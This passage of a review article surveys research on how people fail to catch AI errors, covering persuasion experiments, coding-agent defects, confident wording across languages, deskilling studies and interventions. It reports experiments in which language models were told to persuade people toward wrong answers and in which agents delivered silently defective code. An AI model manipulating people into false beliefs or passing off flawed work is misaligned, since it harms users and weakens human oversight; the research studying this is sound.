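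Another 128 students had the same conversations without feedback. On their fifth question, the assistant persuaded 90% of students if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 88% if it had been right on half of them, and 89% if it had been wrong every time. Persuasion was high from the start and did not grow, so people seem to trust the assistant at first and need evidence to stop. When asked afterwards how often the assistant had been wrong, students gave the always-right one 3.0 on a seven-point scale and the always-wrong one 4.0, but their answers on the final question didn't reflect this doubt.

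Because the first two experiments took place at different times, the third randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. To make persuasion harder, it ended with the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The always-wrong assistant still persuaded about half of the students without feedback to give up the right answer, and about a fifth of those with feedback. Some students instead got only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. Across all groups, these messages succeeded 17% of the time and conversations 42%, so much of the effect came from the arguments.

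The fourth experiment used American adults on Prolific instead of students. The 263 who made the decisions were advised by either GPT-5 or another participant. Over all five questions, including those on which the adviser backed their first answer, they ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, the figures were 83% and 50%. Everyone in this experiment received feedback and nobody had an adviser who was always wrong, so the finding that people fail to detect a consistently wrong assistant without feedback rests on psychology undergraduates, mostly women of about 21, recruited through their university's subject pool.

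Knowing the answer protected people to some extent. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimated that a model instructed to persuade people would succeed with 82% of those who had the right answer but were only 50% confident in it, and with 60% of those who were 90% confident.

### What people who catch errors do differently

Two groups of researchers recorded people as they worked, because a final answer doesn't show how someone came to miss an error. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 77 people at two universities, with an average age of 22. Participants ranked items by importance for survival in an emergency, summarised an article and planned a trip, all with a version of GPT-4 that gave them plausible false information. A browser extension logged their clicks, scrolling,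 typing, copying and pasting.

Participants who kept the false information out of their work tended to read the task carefully before starting, move around the page in small steps, and edit text after pasting it. Those who included it were more likely to skip the reading, copy whole sections, and return to the AI's answer repeatedly. Some of them hesitated over a false statement and asked the assistant about it, but then accepted it. Their check failed because they asked the same assistant that had made the error.

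These are correlations, and a person who is bored or short of time might both copy more and check less. The set-up also favoured copying, because Liu and colleagues told participants to use the assistant and set the time limits so that they would need it to finish.

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people who knew some Python complete six short programming tasks each with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes code by itself. The agent's code was correct on two of the tasks. On two others, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment that pointed to the problem. On the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which the check did not catch. The instructions stated that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was right.

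In one task the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example again or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't have revealed this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero, as it should have been. The researchers traced how far people got with each of the 71 silent defects for which they had a result.

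| Stage reached | Defects | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent defect present | 71 | |
| Some check beyond the required one | 65 | 92% |
| A check of a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Defect recognised | 30 | 86% |
| Defect fixed | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. Almost everyone did some extra checking. Participants missed more defects at the next step than at any other, when they reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work without considering what in particular might be wrong. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant.

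Participants rarely knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. The time they spent was a better guide to whether they had succeeded. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so not all of it can be a cause of success.

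More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. The exact rates are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern fits the view that knowing the subject helps people catch errors more than knowing AI does. Practice and feedback may help too. After three tasks the participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They recognised more of the defects, though they didn't check more often.

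### Do people catch fewer errors as errors become rarer?

Errors were at least as common in these experiments as in those with alert raters. If people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, catch rates will keep falling as models improve. There are two reasons to expect this fall, and only one involves a loss of attention.

The other follows from the rule for where a sensible reader should set the criterion, c, for calling a statement wrong. Suppose a reader's sensitivity, d′, is 2, about the same as that of the people who could open the full article in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, and the stakes on right and wrong statements are equal. The best criterion is then c = ln(β*) ÷ d′, where β* is the number of right answers for every wrong one. The catch rate is the share of the bell curve below d′/2 − c.

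| Share of answers that are wrong | Best criterion, c | Catch rate | Errors missed per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.42 | 72% | 85 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 54 |
| 3% | 1.74 | 23% | 23 |

This imaginary reader never gets tired or careless, yet the share of errors it catches falls by more than two-thirds when errors become ten times rarer. It still misses fewer errors in total, because there are fewer to miss. To show that people had stopped paying attention, researchers would have to find that sensitivity had fallen, or that the criterion had risen further than the rule allows.

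People have to learn how common errors are, and in the study by Jones and colleagues, students who received no feedback did not learn this even when the assistant was wrong every time. Visible failures may have a stronger but brief effect. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. If this pattern is real, a single success is enough to make people less watchful. However, the second figure comes from six people, and the defects differed greatly in difficulty. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before they first saw a visible failure (39%) as after (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

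A larger experiment varied the error rate. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents each time it succeeded. Those who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five.

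People responded to errors, but weakly. Someone who cared only about average winnings would bid 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success, so these bids correspond to chances of 54%, 48% and 42%. The participants had watched the tool succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. They may have disliked risk or doubted their own ability to write the description, which would lower all three bids, but the implied chances still differ by only 12 percentage points, compared with 40 for the tool's actual success rates. Whether the tool failed on simple or complicated diagrams made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more.

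The experiment by Anthis and colleagues measured how willing people were to use a tool after its errors had been revealed. Participants didn't have to find the errors themselves, so the experiment can't show whether people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. The best evidence that they do is still research on data labellers, who miss a larger share of their targets when targets are rare. But those labellers were looking for targets, while someone planning a trip with an assistant usually isn't looking for errors.

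### Confident wording in different languages

How often an error gets through also depends on how the system words it and on how readers take that wording. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, combined the two in one measure:

overreliance risk = share of confident answers that are wrong × share of confident answers that people rely on

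For the first factor, they had three models from 2024 answer 7,494 exam questions in each of several languages and asked the models to include a phrase expressing certainty or uncertainty. For the second, they recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each language pair and showed them hard geography questions with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the AI's answer or look it up. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models.

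| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Confident answers that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The risk was about 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. For a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the risk ranged from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese, mainly because far more of its confident answers were wrong. Those shares of wrong answers come from models that are now two years old, but the reliance rates measure people's behavior and may hold for longer.

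The measure gives the risk per confident answer, but GPT-4o gives confident answers more often in some languages than in others. It used strong wording in 42% of its English answers and 53% of its German ones, so the risk across all its answers is about 3.1% in English and 5.1% in German. In Japanese, 59% of its answers had weak wording, so at most 41% had strong wording and the risk across all answers is at most 4.8%. By this count, the risk is no higher in Japanese than in German. But Japanese speakers were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, so they would also rely on some of the wrong answers that the model hedged.

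Multiplying the two factors assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. Participants in this experiment could not treat them differently, because they never saw the answers. Someone who reads that the capital of Australia is Sydney may know that this is wrong, however confident the sentence sounds, so the measure leaves out any protection that readers' own knowledge gives. It also leaves out wrong answers stated plainly, with no expression of certainty, which are the most common kind of confident error. Models seldom express certainty unless asked to, and according to earlier research that Rathi and colleagues cite, people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones.

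### What planted errors do to the estimates

Some features of these experiments make people look worse at catching errors than they are. Marcoccia and colleagues chose film details that few people remember, and Jones and colleagues told their models to be as persuasive as possible. Participants also had little to lose by missing an error. One participant in the programming study said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher, so they might have found the missing refunds if they had been doing the task at work.

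Other features of these experiments push the estimates up. In the programming study, two tasks in three contained an error of some kind, and participants wore glasses that tracked their eyes. After learning they had failed a task, one participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. People at home have less reason to suspect a trap, and little reason to start checking for errors when their assistant works well most of the time.

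Researchers can also let a model make its own mistakes instead of planting them. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. Participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their usual sources. People can therefore do badly even when no errors are planted. But a patient talking to a doctor or a model can also leave out a symptom or misread good advice, and a low score doesn't separate these failures from a failure to catch an error.

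The choice of error may matter more than any of this. In the programming study, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the refund task and 8% of those in another, although the researchers had not noticed such a gap when they piloted the tasks. With different tasks, the overall rate of 39% could have been almost anywhere between those figures. An estimate for everyday use would need a mix of errors that matches what current models produce, and that mix changes quickly. Most of the film questions that Step 3.5 Flash got wrong were already of little use for producing errors in the stronger models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried.

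## Studies that take the AI away: does reliance wear the skill down?

In the experiments described so far, people worked with an AI's answer in front of them, so a missed error could come from either a lapse of attention or a lost skill. The difference matters because someone who has only stopped checking can start again. To tell the two apart, researchers have to take the AI away and see what people can still do.

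### What such a study has to measure

Suppose a firm's office workers let an assistant read contracts for them for a year, and then average 60% on a test in which they read clauses by themselves. That figure means little without an earlier one. Even if they averaged 70% at the start, the second test may have been harder, or they may have cared less about it. A comparison group of workers, chosen by lot to go without the assistant, would take the same two tests, so researchers could subtract its change:

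effect of using AI = (after − before, with AI) − (after − before, without AI)

If the group that used the assistant fell ten points and the comparison group slipped from 70% to 68%, the assistant accounts for eight of the ten points. Researchers also need to measure performance during the year to see whether people relied on the assistant. They should repeat the final test some weeks later, because tiredness and annoyance at losing a tool pass quickly, whereas a lost skill takes practice to recover.

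*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 paper on how to design such studies, gives an example of what goes wrong without these precautions. Students scored much higher on assignments for which they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. But the two also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the gap doesn't show how AI affected the students' knowledge. The paper also separates skills that people already have from skills they are still forming. An experienced lawyer who hands contracts to an AI assistant may lose some skill at reading them, while a trainee who does the same may never learn to read them. Because the trainee's scores start low and stay low, only a comparison group would reveal the loss.

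People's ability to check an AI's work could decline separately from their ability to do the work themselves. A lawyer might get slower at drafting clauses but still spot an invented precedent immediately, or might keep every legal skill but lose the habit of doubting the assistant. To measure this, researchers would have to test how well people tell right AI answers from wrong ones before and after a period of reliance. The studies below instead measured how well people did a task without AI, so they provide only indirect evidence about error-catching.

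### Two studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Clinics record what each doctor finds, so researchers can compare doctors' unaided performance before and after the clinics introduced AI.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well 19 doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies without AI, before and after they began using it. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average. The centres introduced an AI system in late 2021 as part of a trial in which it was on some days and off others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months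 before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven were relatively inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other six had done more. Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly.

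| | Poland | Norway, inexperienced | Norway, experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding counted | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided, before AI | 28.4% | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| Unaided, after AI arrived | 22.4% | 36.3% | 27.2% |
| Timing of the last measure | AI still in use on other days | AI removed | AI removed |
| Odds ratio, last against first | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

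The odds are the share of procedures with a finding divided by the share without one. The odds ratio divides the later odds by the earlier odds, so 1 means no change. The range in brackets covers the values that fit the data reasonably well.

Critics of the Polish study have concentrated on other changes that winter. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 procedures in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues mention this themselves as a possible cause. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the two sets of patients differed in ways that statistical adjustment may not fully remove. She also notes that the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The doctors may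 have hurried because they had many more procedures to do.

The detection rate with the AI on adds to these doubts. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, less than the 28.4% they had managed alone a few months earlier. Such systems have raised detection in many randomised trials, so perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. But doctors whose skill had declined would also find fewer with the AI on, so this figure doesn't show which explanation is right.

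The fall was also very uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found an adenoma in about 40 more procedures in the second period, and the women account for roughly two-thirds of that shortfall. The centres that had found the most adenomas beforehand also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues concede that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones regardless of what happens in between.

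Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) raise a less convincing objection in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. They argue that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with two other measures that did not fall significantly, the average number of adenomas per procedure and the number of advanced adenomas. But the average did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about 20% is almost the same proportion as in the main result, and it was not statistically significant because the counts vary so much between patients. There were too few advanced adenomas, roughly 50 in the first period and 40 in the second, for the study to rule out a sizeable decline.

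Doctors may also have shifted their attention without losing skill. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors used to the AI's markings spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what they find. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Three of the Polish study's researchers, replying to this and other letters, described their own work as "hypothesis-generating".

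The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. It counted only polyps that the doctor judged to be at least 5 mm across. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which AI assistance helped most with adenomas of 5 mm or less, so doctors could have got worse at finding these without the Norwegian figures showing it. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, and ordinary learning may have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 procedures each in that phase. The others had mostly found more polyps from the start, which is why the group's raw rate rose by more than four points while the odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between doctors, stayed close to 1. The AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may have had little reason to rely on it.

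The two results are closer than they look, because a loss of three or four percentage points among experienced doctors would fit both studies. Applied to the starting rates, the Norwegian intervals run from about 23% to 31% for experienced doctors and from 27% to 39% for inexperienced doctors, so either group's rate could have fallen or risen. The Polish interval runs from 17% to 26%. The difference between the Polish odds ratio and the one for experienced Norwegian doctors could also be due to chance (p is about 0.07).

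If the difference is real, it may be because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues point this out and note that any effect might fade once the AI is permanently removed. Fading would suggest that the doctors had changed how they look rather than lost a skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. But the Polish doctors knew that the AI was off, so the habit would have to carry over from the days when they used it.

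A third colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use and that doctors who were already good at detection improved faster. In an editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Sinonquel calls the result a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors' skills change over three years anyway. None of the three colonoscopy studies compared its doctors with colleagues who never used the AI.

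### Skills that people are still learning

Randomised trials are easier to run with learners, because researchers can decide who gets the AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some could use a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Others had a tutor version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a comparison group had only traditional materials such as the textbook. Everyone then took a test without AI.

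KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students who worked without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test. Students with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI, so the hints prevented the harm but did not improve learning. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have wrongly concluded that both groups had learned more than the students without AI.

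Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among adults. They randomly assigned 52 software developers to do a learning task with or without AI, then tested them all without it. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which uses the trial as supporting evidence, the AI users scored 17% lower and did not finish the task significantly faster. The score difference was 0.74 standard deviations, which means a random member of the group without AI would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time. With so few participants, the true difference could be anything from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

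The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the part of programming closest to catching an AI's mistakes. Developers who can't debug their own code are unlikely to spot the errors in an assistant's. Those who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, but the developers chose how to use it, and weaker ones may have delegated more.

AI can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* studied 274 people and found learning gains of 17% for those given mathematics help written by ChatGPT, compared with under 2% for those given no help. The ChatGPT help was already written, whereas the Turkish students could ask their chatbot for the answer. *AI Cosmos* (2026) found that learning gains were 0.56 standard deviations (0.10 to 1.05) larger with a system built for learning than with a plain assistant. The other comparison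 group used an AI teacher, so the result shows that design matters, but not that either system beats studying alone.

Research on calculators also gives some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. They add that a calculator leaves the person to decide what to calculate, while a language model can take over the whole problem. They consider it an open question whether that difference is enough to reverse the result.

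### Giving up sooner

Most people who use an assistant aren't trying to learn anything. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested American adults recruited through Prolific on fraction arithmetic and reading comprehension. In each of three experiments, some participants, chosen at random, could use GPT-5, which was preloaded with the solution to every problem. After about ten minutes, they lost access without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do without AI. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

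| Last three problems, without AI | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, had used AI / had not | 57% / 74% | 71% / 77% | 76% / 89% |
| Skipped, had used AI / had not | 20% / 11% | 10% / 7% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve earlier problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the comparison group but only 3% of the AI group, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took beforehand. The gap shrank from 17 points to six but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer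 significant.

Part of the gap comes from skipped problems. If people who had used the AI had skipped no more often than the others, and had solved the additional problems they attempted at their usual rate, the gap would have been about two-fifths smaller in all three experiments. The rest comes from wrong answers, and missed practice could explain much of that. In the second experiment, the comparison group had already worked through 11 problems by themselves when the AI was removed. Adults are unlikely to forget how to do fractions in ten minutes, so these experiments are better evidence about effort and practice than about the loss of an established skill.

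In the second experiment, later scores varied with how people said they had used the AI. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Those who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, compared with 77% for the comparison group, which had no AI. People who chose not to use the AI were probably better at fractions or keener to do the work, and the easy test at the start may not have picked this up. Differences in skill or motivation may also explain some of the low score among those who asked for answers.

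Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI and don't know how long the effect lasts. They cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates still did worse some time after AI-assisted coursework. Even a brief effect could weaken checking if it recurs every time someone closes an assistant, since people who give up on a fraction problem may also give up on looking for a source.

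### A month of judging the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to error-catching. Participants had to tell true material from false in a set of news headlines with pictures, some real and some generated by AI. They did this in three sessions, at the start, after two weeks and after four. The researchers recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain through Prolific and analysed the 67 who completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

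In each session, participants first judged four items alone, two of them fake. They then discussed the same four with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search the web and look for flaws in the pictures. The researchers had told it to persuade people of the right answer, for up to nine rounds per item. Participants then judged new items without help. The study therefore measured people's judgments before, during and after AI use, repeatedly over a month, but it had no comparison group that judged the same news without the chatbot.

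After talking to the chatbot, people were 21 percentage points more accurate on average than before, and they gave up a wrong judgement in 81% of the conversations that began with one. But their unaided judgements did not improve.

| Unaided accuracy | Change from week 0 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| Start of session, before talking to the AI | −6.8 points (−15.3 to +1.7) |
| End of session, new items after talking to the AI | −15.3 points |
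| End of session, fake items only (from the trend) | about −26 points |
| End of session, real items only (from the trend) | about −3 points, not significant |

Participants got much worse at recognising fakes at the end of a session but stayed about as good at recognising real news. This pattern helps to show whether they lost skill or just became less ready to object. A reader who starts by catching 75% of fakes and accepting 75% of real items has a sensitivity, d′, of 1.35. If that reader only became more trusting, a 26-point fall in the catch rate would come with a rise in correct acceptances from 75% to about 91%. The study's margin of error for real items allows a rise of at most nine points, so growing trust alone would not explain the result for this reader. If acceptances stayed at 75%, the reader's d′ would fall to about 0.65. The participants seem to have become worse at telling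 fakes from real news, at least for the few minutes after a conversation.

It is much less clear whether they lost anything that lasted. A better test of that is their accuracy at the start of a session, after two weeks away from the chatbot. It fell less than half as much as accuracy at the end of sessions, and the fall could be due to chance. Two weeks after the first session, it had risen slightly, by 3.4 points. Rani and colleagues attribute the steeper fall at the end of sessions at least partly to short-term dependence or tiredness. Tiredness would have lowered scores in the first session too, so it alone could explain the fall only if it grew from one session to the next. It may well have, since by the third session people were repeating the same 40-minute exercise for the second time.

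Harder items could also have contributed to the decline. The study spread only 49 items over three sessions, so a few unusually convincing fakes in the last one would lower the scores. Each measure also rests on at most 268 judgements per session. The study had no comparison group facing the same fakes and the same boredom, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the decline. It better supports the narrower claim that a month of accurate, persuasive help didn't measurably improve people's ability to spot fakes by themselves.

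Some participants believed otherwise. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as having started out sceptical of the AI and later felt that it had taught them something. One complained in the first session that the AI cited no sources, but said by the last session that it had taught them to compare several. Agreement with the chatbot in participants' messages also rose from 21% to 28.5%, while signs of independent reasoning stayed at around 7%.

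Guiding questions from the chatbot might have worked better. People did somewhat better on fakes afterwards when it had asked such questions (correlation 0.29, p = 0.047), although they tended to be less accurate during the conversation. But the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, and with that many comparisons, a correlation this weak could be due to chance.

### From unaided skill to catching errors

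The participants in the news study never had to catch the chatbot in an error, because the researchers had tested it on 55 items and removed the six it misjudged before the study began. People who came to agree with it more were responding sensibly, because it had been right every time they could tell. They were also getting a month's practice in accepting an AI's verdicts, when doubting one would never have helped them. The study can't show how they would have treated a wrong verdict.

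The other studies are relevant because they concern the knowledge people need to catch errors. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, more skilled programmers fixed more of the agent's silent defects. If AI use leaves developers with less understanding of their code, as it did in the trial by Shen and Tamkin, they should also catch fewer of an assistant's mistakes. Likewise, a doctor who is worse at finding adenomas will miss more of the ones the AI fails to mark. It is plausible that AI use reduces skill and that reduced skill leads to more missed errors, but nobody has followed the same people through both steps, so we don't know how many more errors they would miss.

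Aviation has a longer record of this problem. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Those abilities are closer to error-catching than manual flying is. However, in their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers cite a study in which heavy automation weakened manual flying. Unlike chatbot users, pilots are also professionals who must regularly show that they can manage without the aid.

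Only the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Rani and colleagues tested adults from outside a particular school or profession. Liu's team exposed people to AI for about ten minutes, and Rani's team followed 67 people without a comparison group. Both teams recruited from Prolific, whose members are used to online tasks and choose to take part. Some people say in surveys that AI has made them less confident in their abilities, but confidence is a poor measure of ability.

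Members of the public may have little skill to lose on many of the questions they ask an assistant. An office worker who has never learned to judge a contract clause can't lose that ability, so the doctors' results have little bearing on such a person. The trials with learners are more relevant, because without an assistant the worker might have picked up some contract law by looking things up or asking a colleague, and may now learn less.

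## Experiments that try to raise the catch rate

A lesson or a tool can raise people's catch rate just by making them more suspicious, which lowers their criterion (c) without improving their sensitivity (d′). Only some of the experiments below included right answers as well as wrong ones, so the others can't show whether people's judgement improved.

### Teaching people where a model fails

People who have seen a language model write a poem may assume that it can also do simple arithmetic. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tried to correct such assumptions. They used software to sort a model's mistakes into groups, describe each group in words, and turn the descriptions into advice on when to use the model. The advice didn't make people more accurate at answering exam questions with help from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching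 People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

One possibility was that the model's errors were too scattered for people to learn where it fails. The researchers took 4,900 school mathematics problems, already labelled by topic, and looked for topics on which a model gave at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. GPT-3.5 had five such topics, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, with 11.2% of its errors. Both models therefore had failure patterns that people could be taught, but these covered a smaller share of GPT-4o's errors. A person who always avoided using GPT-4o on its weak topic would avoid only about one error in nine. Avoiding a topic also means losing the model's correct answers on it, two for each wrong one if the topic only just meets the threshold.

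The automatic descriptions were a more likely cause. Stringham and colleagues scored how well the descriptions matched the known weak topics on a scale from one to five, and the 2023 method never averaged more than 3.25. Showing a language model all the mistakes and asking it what they had in common usually worked better.

Stringham and colleagues also objected that the earlier researchers had measured success by the combined accuracy of the person and the model. Someone may know that a model is bad at statistics and still use its answer, because they can't do statistics either. Stringham and colleagues therefore tested whether people could predict when the model would fail. Twenty participants, all doctoral students in language technology or their friends, marked whether they would use AI for each of 20 exam questions, would not, or were uncertain. They then studied descriptions of GPT-3.5's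 strengths and weaknesses, practised, and marked the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations.

The gain in scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because there was no comparison group and a second look at the same questions may have helped by itself. The scoring also favoured the second round. The correct response to questions that fitted none of the descriptions was "uncertain". Nobody got these questions right in the first round, when there were no descriptions to compare them with, but 63% of responses to them were right in the second. If they made up five of each person's 20 questions, as the set-up suggests, they alone would have raised the average score by about 16 percentage points. The total gain was 20 points for participants without graduate training in computer science and 11 for those with it.

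Results for individual subjects show what participants learned.

| Subject | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions covered the first two subjects but not the last two. Participants had learned that the model did well on sociology questions, and they seem to have assumed this included moral scenarios. They predicted that the model would fail on moral scenarios 16 times before the lesson and three times after it. A lesson about a model's strengths can therefore create overreliance in a subject it didn't cover.

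The whole session, including both tests, took at most 75 minutes. That is a modest amount of time if the lesson stays useful, but this one was about a model from 2023, and people would need new advice whenever they changed models. It may also be hard to teach the general public this way. Stringham and colleagues first tried six people from Prolific, and were confident that two of them, but not the other four, had understood the task.

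### Questions to answer before accepting a plan

Designers can also make people stop and think before they accept a model's work, a step researchers call a cognitive forcing function. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such steps on the plans that AI systems increasingly present before a long task. They had 214 people on Prolific review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as an analysis of product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft. One plan had an incorrect step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps.

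After a first look at the draft, one group chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed. Another group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the draft, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the seeded error.

People who answered the what-if question accepted flawed drafts most often, even more often than people given no question. People who looked for assumptions accepted them least often. Only the difference between the what-if and assumptions groups was statistically significant, so the main results don't establish that either question is better or worse than none. The assumptions group also wrongly rejected the fewest sound drafts, though this could be due to chance. If both differences are real, looking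 for assumptions helped people tell flawed drafts from sound ones, rather than just making them more critical. Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for both questions, 52% for no question and 58% for the what-if group. That is the exact reverse of the order in the main results, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent. Perhaps these percentages are for wrong judgements instead of right ones, which would also explain why flawed drafts appear easier to judge than sound ones here but harder in the main results. If so, looking for assumptions would have raised accuracy from 48% to 67%. As published, though, the two analyses support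 opposite conclusions about which question to use.

The questions didn't significantly increase the mental effort people reported. One of the 12 other people interviewed had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking, and looking for assumptions led them to a step that relied on information the AI had never received. Some of this help may have come from the answer options, which GPT-4o wrote for each step of the plan and which could have hinted at the flaw.

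### Buttons and searches

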